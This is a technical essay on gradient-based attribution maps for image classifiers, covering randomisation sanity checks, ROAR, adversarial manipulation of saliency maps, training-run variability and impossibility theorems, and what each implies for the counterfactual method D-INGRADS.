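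The outline survives because of the factor that multiplies the gradient. Suppose scrambling the weights produces a gradient unrelated to the old one, and the entries of both are normally distributed around zero. The signed products are then uncorrelated. In absolute value, however, a bright pixel tends to score high in both maps, and a pixel of value zero scores zero in both. If $D$ is the absolute value of the multiplying factor, the correlation between the two absolute maps is

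$$\rho = \frac{\frac{2}{\pi}\,\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\mathrm{E}[D^2] - \frac{2}{\pi}\,\mathrm{E}[D]^2}$$

| Factor that multiplies the gradient | Signed maps | Absolute maps |
|---|---|---|
| Same value at every pixel (bare gradient) | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Digit with a fifth of the pixels white, the rest black | 0 | 0.58 |
| Difference image with a tenth of the pixels changed equally | 0 | 0.61 |

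Sparse images are the worst case, which fits what Adebayo and colleagues found when they multiplied images by random numbers. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues computed integrated gradients and DeepLIFT without the final multiplication, and the maps became sensitive to randomisation.

More recent measurements show the same pattern. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares maps from trained and fully randomised networks on 565 ImageNet photographs. The table shows rank correlations of absolute scores for two convolutional networks and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

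| Map | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.165 |

Input times gradient is missing from the comparison, but VGG-16 is a ReLU network, so LRP-ε should be nearly the same method there if $\varepsilon$ is small. Its 0.341 is the highest value of any method on that network. (The other two networks kept some trained parameters, such as those of the normalisation layers, so their correlations may be slightly too high.)

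### Whether the test is fair

Pure noise scores very well on the randomisation test, because noise computed before the network's weights are scrambled doesn't resemble noise computed afterwards. This is the first objection Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make to the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are noisy, so part of the gradients' good score may come from noise.

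They also ran an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, covering the regions each method scored highest with blurred copies and recording how far the class score dropped. The score dropped further for regions chosen by guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP than for those chosen by the gradient, input times gradient or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation had failed the randomisation test, so a method can fail that test and still find regions that affect the class score.

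Their other objection is that randomising the top layers of a network leaves much of its behaviour unchanged. The lower layers still respond strongly to a face and weakly to a patch of lake, and random weights above them tend to preserve that contrast. If one group of features is five times as active as another group of the same size, a theorem by Binder and colleagues shows that the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of contributing more under random weights. In networks with shortcuts around their layers, such as ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated. A faithful map should change only slightly in such cases.

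They conclude that the test is suitable for detecting whether the weights affect a map at all, but not for ranking the methods that pass, and that it should use signed scores. Input times gradient passes by that standard. But the outline people see in a heatmap doesn't depend on the weights, so anyone who reads only the outline runs the risk that Adebayo and colleagues warned about.

*GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for inspecting weather and ocean models that offers input times gradient for a quick overview and integrated gradients for more accurate results. Its heatmaps keep the signs of the scores, but it ranks input variables by the sum of their absolute scores. If the gradients were random and equally large for all variables, an input-times-gradient ranking would follow the average size of each variable's values.

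The result of a sanity check also depends on the images. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), combined two objects in one image, for example a shape and a digit, and trained one network to recognise the shape and another the digit. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label, and they looked different from the maps of a random network. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version of the check. In an ordinary photograph, the object that determines the label is usually also the most conspicuous one, so a map can highlight it for either reason.

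Other papers changed the method or the test procedure. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) removes a pixel from one class's map if its attribution for another class is stronger. With this change, the outline of a 3 disappeared from the map of a network trained on random labels. But in a random network, the pixels that remain are left by chance, so the map is speckled, and speckled maps score well on the test. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, a newer version of the test averages results over noisy copies of the input, which should reduce the advantage of speckled maps.

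### The residual under random weights

D-INGRADS would probably do badly on the randomisation test. It multiplies the gradient by $x_C - x_R$, which is zero over most of the image if the generator made few changes, and takes the absolute value. Under the assumptions of the first table, a trained classifier and a scrambled one would produce maps with a correlation of about 0.61. The scrambled classifier's map would have a correlation of 0.78 with the residual. Smoothing the map into a mask would bring the two even closer, because it averages out the random gradient and leaves the shape of the changed region.

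The DAC scores Eckstein and colleagues report for their VGG classifiers are consistent with this, since D-INGRADS scored within 0.02 of the residual on all four data sets. D-INGRADS with a random classifier would give roughly the residual after averaging out the noise, so their comparison already works as an informal randomisation test.

The rest of the procedure offers some protection. A scrambled classifier would rarely give the counterfactual a probability of 0.8 for class $j$, so the filter would usually reject the pair before anyone saw a map. Copying the masked region back would also have little systematic effect on the classifier's output, and the DAC score would show this.

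A working classifier that uses only some of the changes is more worrying. Suppose the generator redraws both the cleft and the vesicles of a synapse, but the classifier responds only to the cleft. The pair passes the filter. If the gradient is noisy over the vesicles, the map highlights them too, and copying back the whole mask still restores the class. Only copying the two structures separately reveals the error.

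A better randomisation test for D-INGRADS, based on Yona and Greenfeld's idea, would use image pairs with two known changes and train one classifier on each change. The two classifiers' maps of the same pair should then highlight different places. The residual cannot pass this test because it is the same for both classifiers.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

When someone blanks out the most important pixels and the classifier fails, the blanks themselves may be the cause. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) addresses this with ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which blanks the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image and then trains a new network. Because this network was trained on images with blanks, a loss of accuracy should reflect lost information. By this measure, the bare gradient and integrated gradients did no better than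 a random choice of pixels. Some variants that combined many noisy copies of the gradient did much better.

Retraining removes the problem with blanks, but it changes what the test measures. Suppose each image contains two marks that both identify the class, and the original classifier uses only the one on the left. A correct map highlights only that mark. When it is removed, the retrained network learns to use the mark on the right and is just as accurate. Under ROAR, this would count as a failure of the map, although the map was correct about the original classifier. The shape of the blanks can also reveal the class, as when removing the pixels of a 3 leaves a hole shaped like a 3.

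ROAR would be a poor way to show that D-INGRADS depends on the classifier. The residual is computed without the classifier, but it would probably still score well because the generator was trained to change whatever distinguishes the classes in the data.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, used a more direct comparison called DiffROAR. They trained one network on images that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another on images that kept only the bottom-ranked ones. If the ranking is good, the first network should be more accurate. The gradients of ordinary classifiers often failed this test, but those of adversarially robust classifiers, which were trained on deliberately perturbed images, did better.

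To find out why, they built BlockMNIST. Each image contains a digit and a meaningless patch, stacked in either order. Only the digit determines the class, but the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the patch as well. They attribute this to information leaking between images. The network must be able to read a digit in either position, so it's sensitive to both, even when one contains the patch.

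A linear classifier is enough to show this. Let each block have two pixels, with digit A stored as $(1, 0)$, digit B as $(0, 1)$ and the patch as $(0.5, 0.5)$. The logit of A minus the logit of B is

$$g = 2t_1 - 2t_2 + 2b_1 - 2b_2$$

where $t$ is the top block and $b$ the bottom one. The patch adds nothing to $g$ in either position. The real image has digit A on top, and the generator turns it into B and leaves the patch alone.

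| Absolute scores | $t_1$ | $t_2$ | $b_1$ (patch) | $b_2$ (patch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare gradient | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Input times gradient | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D-INGRADS, using the logit difference | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

D-INGRADS avoids the leak in this example because the generator leaves the patch unchanged. If the generator also brightened both pixels of the patch by 0.1, each would score 0.2, even though the two changes cancel and the classifier's output stays the same. A generator that redraws much of the background would bring back much of the leak.

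Using a robust classifier instead gives more reliable gradients, but the map then explains that classifier, which may use different features from the original.

### A term shared by every logit

The extra $5p_2$ in the three-pixel example raised both logits and left the probabilities the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out how general this freedom is. Take any function $h$ of the image and add it to every logit:

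$$\tilde S_c(x) = S_c(x) + h(x)$$

The softmax multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same $e^{h(x)}$, so every probability stays the same, and so does any training loss computed from the probabilities. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla h$, which can be any picture at all. To make input times gradient draw a chosen map $t$ on an image $x$, it's enough to choose

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_k} = \frac{t_k}{x_k} - \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_k}$$

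at every pixel that isn't zero. Kindermans and colleagues obtained their cat by changing how the images were stored. Here the images stay the same, and only a part of the network that has no influence on its decisions changes.

The difference between two logits is immune, since $h$ cancels in the subtraction. The gradient of a probability is immune as well. In the formula given earlier for that gradient, the added terms come to

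$$P_c\left(\nabla h - \sum_k P_k \nabla h\right) = 0$$

because the probabilities add up to 1.

This problem therefore doesn't affect D-INGRADS if the code follows Eckstein and colleagues' definition, which uses probabilities. If the code differentiates a single logit instead, pixels that are the same in both images still score zero, but the changed pixels can have any score.

The argument shows that training doesn't rule out a misleading shared term, but not how large the term is in typical networks. One can look for a large shared term by computing logit maps for several classes. If the maps all look alike, a shared term may dominate them. Subtracting one class's gradient from another's removes that term.

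### Changing the map without changing the prediction

Nielsen and colleagues list as a requirement that a small change to the image should not alter the map much if the decision stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that popular methods violate this. They found changes too small to notice that moved the highlighted area without changing the predicted class. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* that such changes can even make the map match a picture chosen in advance.

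The geometric reason is that the prediction depends on the height of a function, while the map depends on its slope. All the images with the same output as a given one form a surface in pixel space, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. One can move along the surface without changing the output. If it bends sharply, the perpendicular swings round after a short step. For a smooth function with a matrix $H$ of second derivatives, a small step $\delta$ changes the gradient by about

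$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

An image with 16,384 pixels has 16,383 independent directions in which the output stays the same to first order, so the image can be altered in many ways that change the gradient's direction without changing the prediction.

According to *Playing the Network Backward*, Dombrowski and colleagues later proposed replacing ReLU with Softplus, a rounded version of it, as a defence. The smoother network has less curvature to exploit, so the map is more stable, but the map explains a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction.

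Someone with access to the network can change the map without changing the image or the prediction. Suppose two neighbouring pixels $a$ and $b$ are equal in every real image, and someone adds $10(a - b)$ to the logit of one class. The added term is zero on all real images, so accuracy tests can't detect it, but the gradient of that logit rises by 10 at $a$ and falls by 10 at $b$. If both pixels have the value 0.5, their signed input-times-gradient scores change by 5 and −5. Taking the gradient of the probability instead of the logit doesn't prevent this, because the term isn't added to every logit.

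Real images approximately satisfy many such regularities, so they occupy only a thin part of the space of possible pixel grids. Training determines the classifier's output on that part but does little to determine how the output changes in directions that lead away from it, and the gradient includes those directions too. Sarpong and Commey treat it as well documented that manipulations of this general kind can produce arbitrary maps while barely changing the prediction.

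For D-INGRADS, the consequences depend on where the generator made changes:

- If it left $a$ and $b$ alone, both score zero, and the manipulation has no effect on the map.
- If it brightened both by 0.3, the added term contributes 3 and −3 to the logit version of the map. The two cancel in the output, but the absolute value hides that.

D-IG, which averages gradients along the straight line between the images, would give the same false scores here, because $a$ and $b$ stay equal in every blend and the added slopes are the same everywhere.

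Copying the region back is a better defence because it relies on the classifier's output rather than its gradients. If the mask includes both pixels, the added term stays at zero and copying reveals that the scores are false. But if the mask covers $a$ and not $b$, the resulting image has $a \neq b$, and the altered classifier responds strongly to it. Smoothing the mask makes this less likely, but it can still happen at the edges.

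The generator gives an attacker a second target. A slight change to the real image might leave the classifier's output the same but lead the generator to produce a different counterfactual, which would move the highlighted region. I know of no test of this, but generators are deep networks too, and I see no obvious reason they would be harder to disturb than classifiers.

### Maps from different training runs

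Retraining a network from a different random start can change its attribution map, even if nobody attacks the network. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, measured this with electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, on more than 870,000 recordings, and compared twelve attribution methods. All the networks were accurate, with an average area under the ROC curve above 0.95 for every diagnosis (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

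For the same recording, method and diagnosis, maps from different training runs had an average correlation of only 0.52. This average covers all twelve methods, so it isn't specific to input times gradient. Most methods fell between 0.41 and 0.65, with Guided GradCAM lowest at 0.29 and SmoothGrad highest at 0.82.

Arends and colleagues count the low agreement against the maps, citing the principle that functionally equivalent models should receive the same attributions, but similar accuracy doesn't make two networks functionally equivalent. If one relies on the P wave of a heartbeat and the other on the rhythm, correct maps should disagree. The result does show that a map from a single network is weak evidence of which features of a heartbeat indicate a disease. It doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the networks and how much from noise in the maps.

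The same study repeated the randomisation test, and its results seem to reverse those from 2018. After complete randomisation, the correlation for input times gradient fell to near zero, while the saliency map and SmoothGrad kept some correlation. The sign is probably the reason again, because the study used Captum, whose saliency routine takes absolute values by default, whereas its input-times-gradient routine keeps the sign. Absolute maps of two unrelated networks can correlate just because both networks respond more to some parts of a heartbeat than to others. This may also explain some of SmoothGrad's high agreement between training runs.

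In a perturbation test, they replaced the top-ranked 30% of each recording, in thirty steps, with values interpolated from neighbouring points plus some noise.

| Method that ranked the points | Area under the ROC curve afterwards |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| Input times gradient, saliency, DeepLiftSHAP | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| GradCAM | 0.92 |

This is a good result for input times gradient, which did better than integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. However, the networks were not retrained, so the predictions may have worsened partly because the added noise made the recordings unusual. A method that scatters its top-ranked points over the whole heartbeat also scatters the noise, which could harm the prediction more than noise confined to one region.

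Arends and colleagues suggest counterfactual explanations as a promising alternative but did not test them. A comparison of D-INGRADS maps between training runs would be easy to misread. The cycle-GAN learns independently of the classifier, so ten classifiers could share the same image pair, and all ten maps would contain the same factor $x_C - x_R$. If a tenth of the pixels changed, ten unrelated gradients would give absolute maps with an average correlation of about 0.61. That is higher than 0.52, so any claim that D-INGRADS is more consistent would have to compare its correlation with this chance level or use signed scores.

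### What completeness can't guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general limit on methods that satisfy both completeness and *linearity*. Completeness means that the scores add up to the whole change in output. Linearity means that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

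For any such method and a sufficiently rich class of models, such as neural networks, the scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves. This includes inferring whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, or whether the model relies on a spurious feature.

One pixel is enough to show the problem. Let it be 0 in the baseline and 1 in the image, and compare two classifiers:

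$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = x + 6x(1 - x)$$

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image, so any complete method must give the single pixel a score of 1 in both cases. But the slopes at the image are 1 and −5, so slightly dimming the pixel lowers the first output and raises the second, a difference the score can't show.

| Method | Complete | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, SHAP (based on Shapley values) | Yes | Yes |
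| D-IG for a fixed image pair, signed | Yes | Yes |
| Input times gradient, signed | Only in special cases, such as ReLU networks without biases | Yes |
| D-INGRADS before the absolute value | Not in general | Yes |
| D-INGRADS | No | No |

Sarpong and Commey's summary of the result is that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That is broader than the theorem described here. Integrated gradients satisfies both properties, and the theorem shows that having them isn't enough to make the scores informative about the model's behaviour.

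Input times gradient and D-INGRADS mostly fall outside the theorem, but that isn't a reason to prefer them. In the one-pixel example, input times gradient gives 1 for the first classifier and −5 for the second. The signs correctly predict the effect of a slight change, but −5 is far from the total change of 1. If the same two points are the real image and the counterfactual, D-INGRADS gives the second classifier a score of 5, and taking the absolute value also discards the sign. The complete methods get the total right but can be wrong about the effect of small changes, which a single gradient predicts correctly.

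The theorem describes the worst case, and a trained classifier may behave much better than $f_2$. Still, based on the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know about the model, then testing that by running the model repeatedly. For example, to test whether the cleft alone separates the two classes in a pair of synapse images, you can copy just the cleft from one image to the other and see whether the classification changes.
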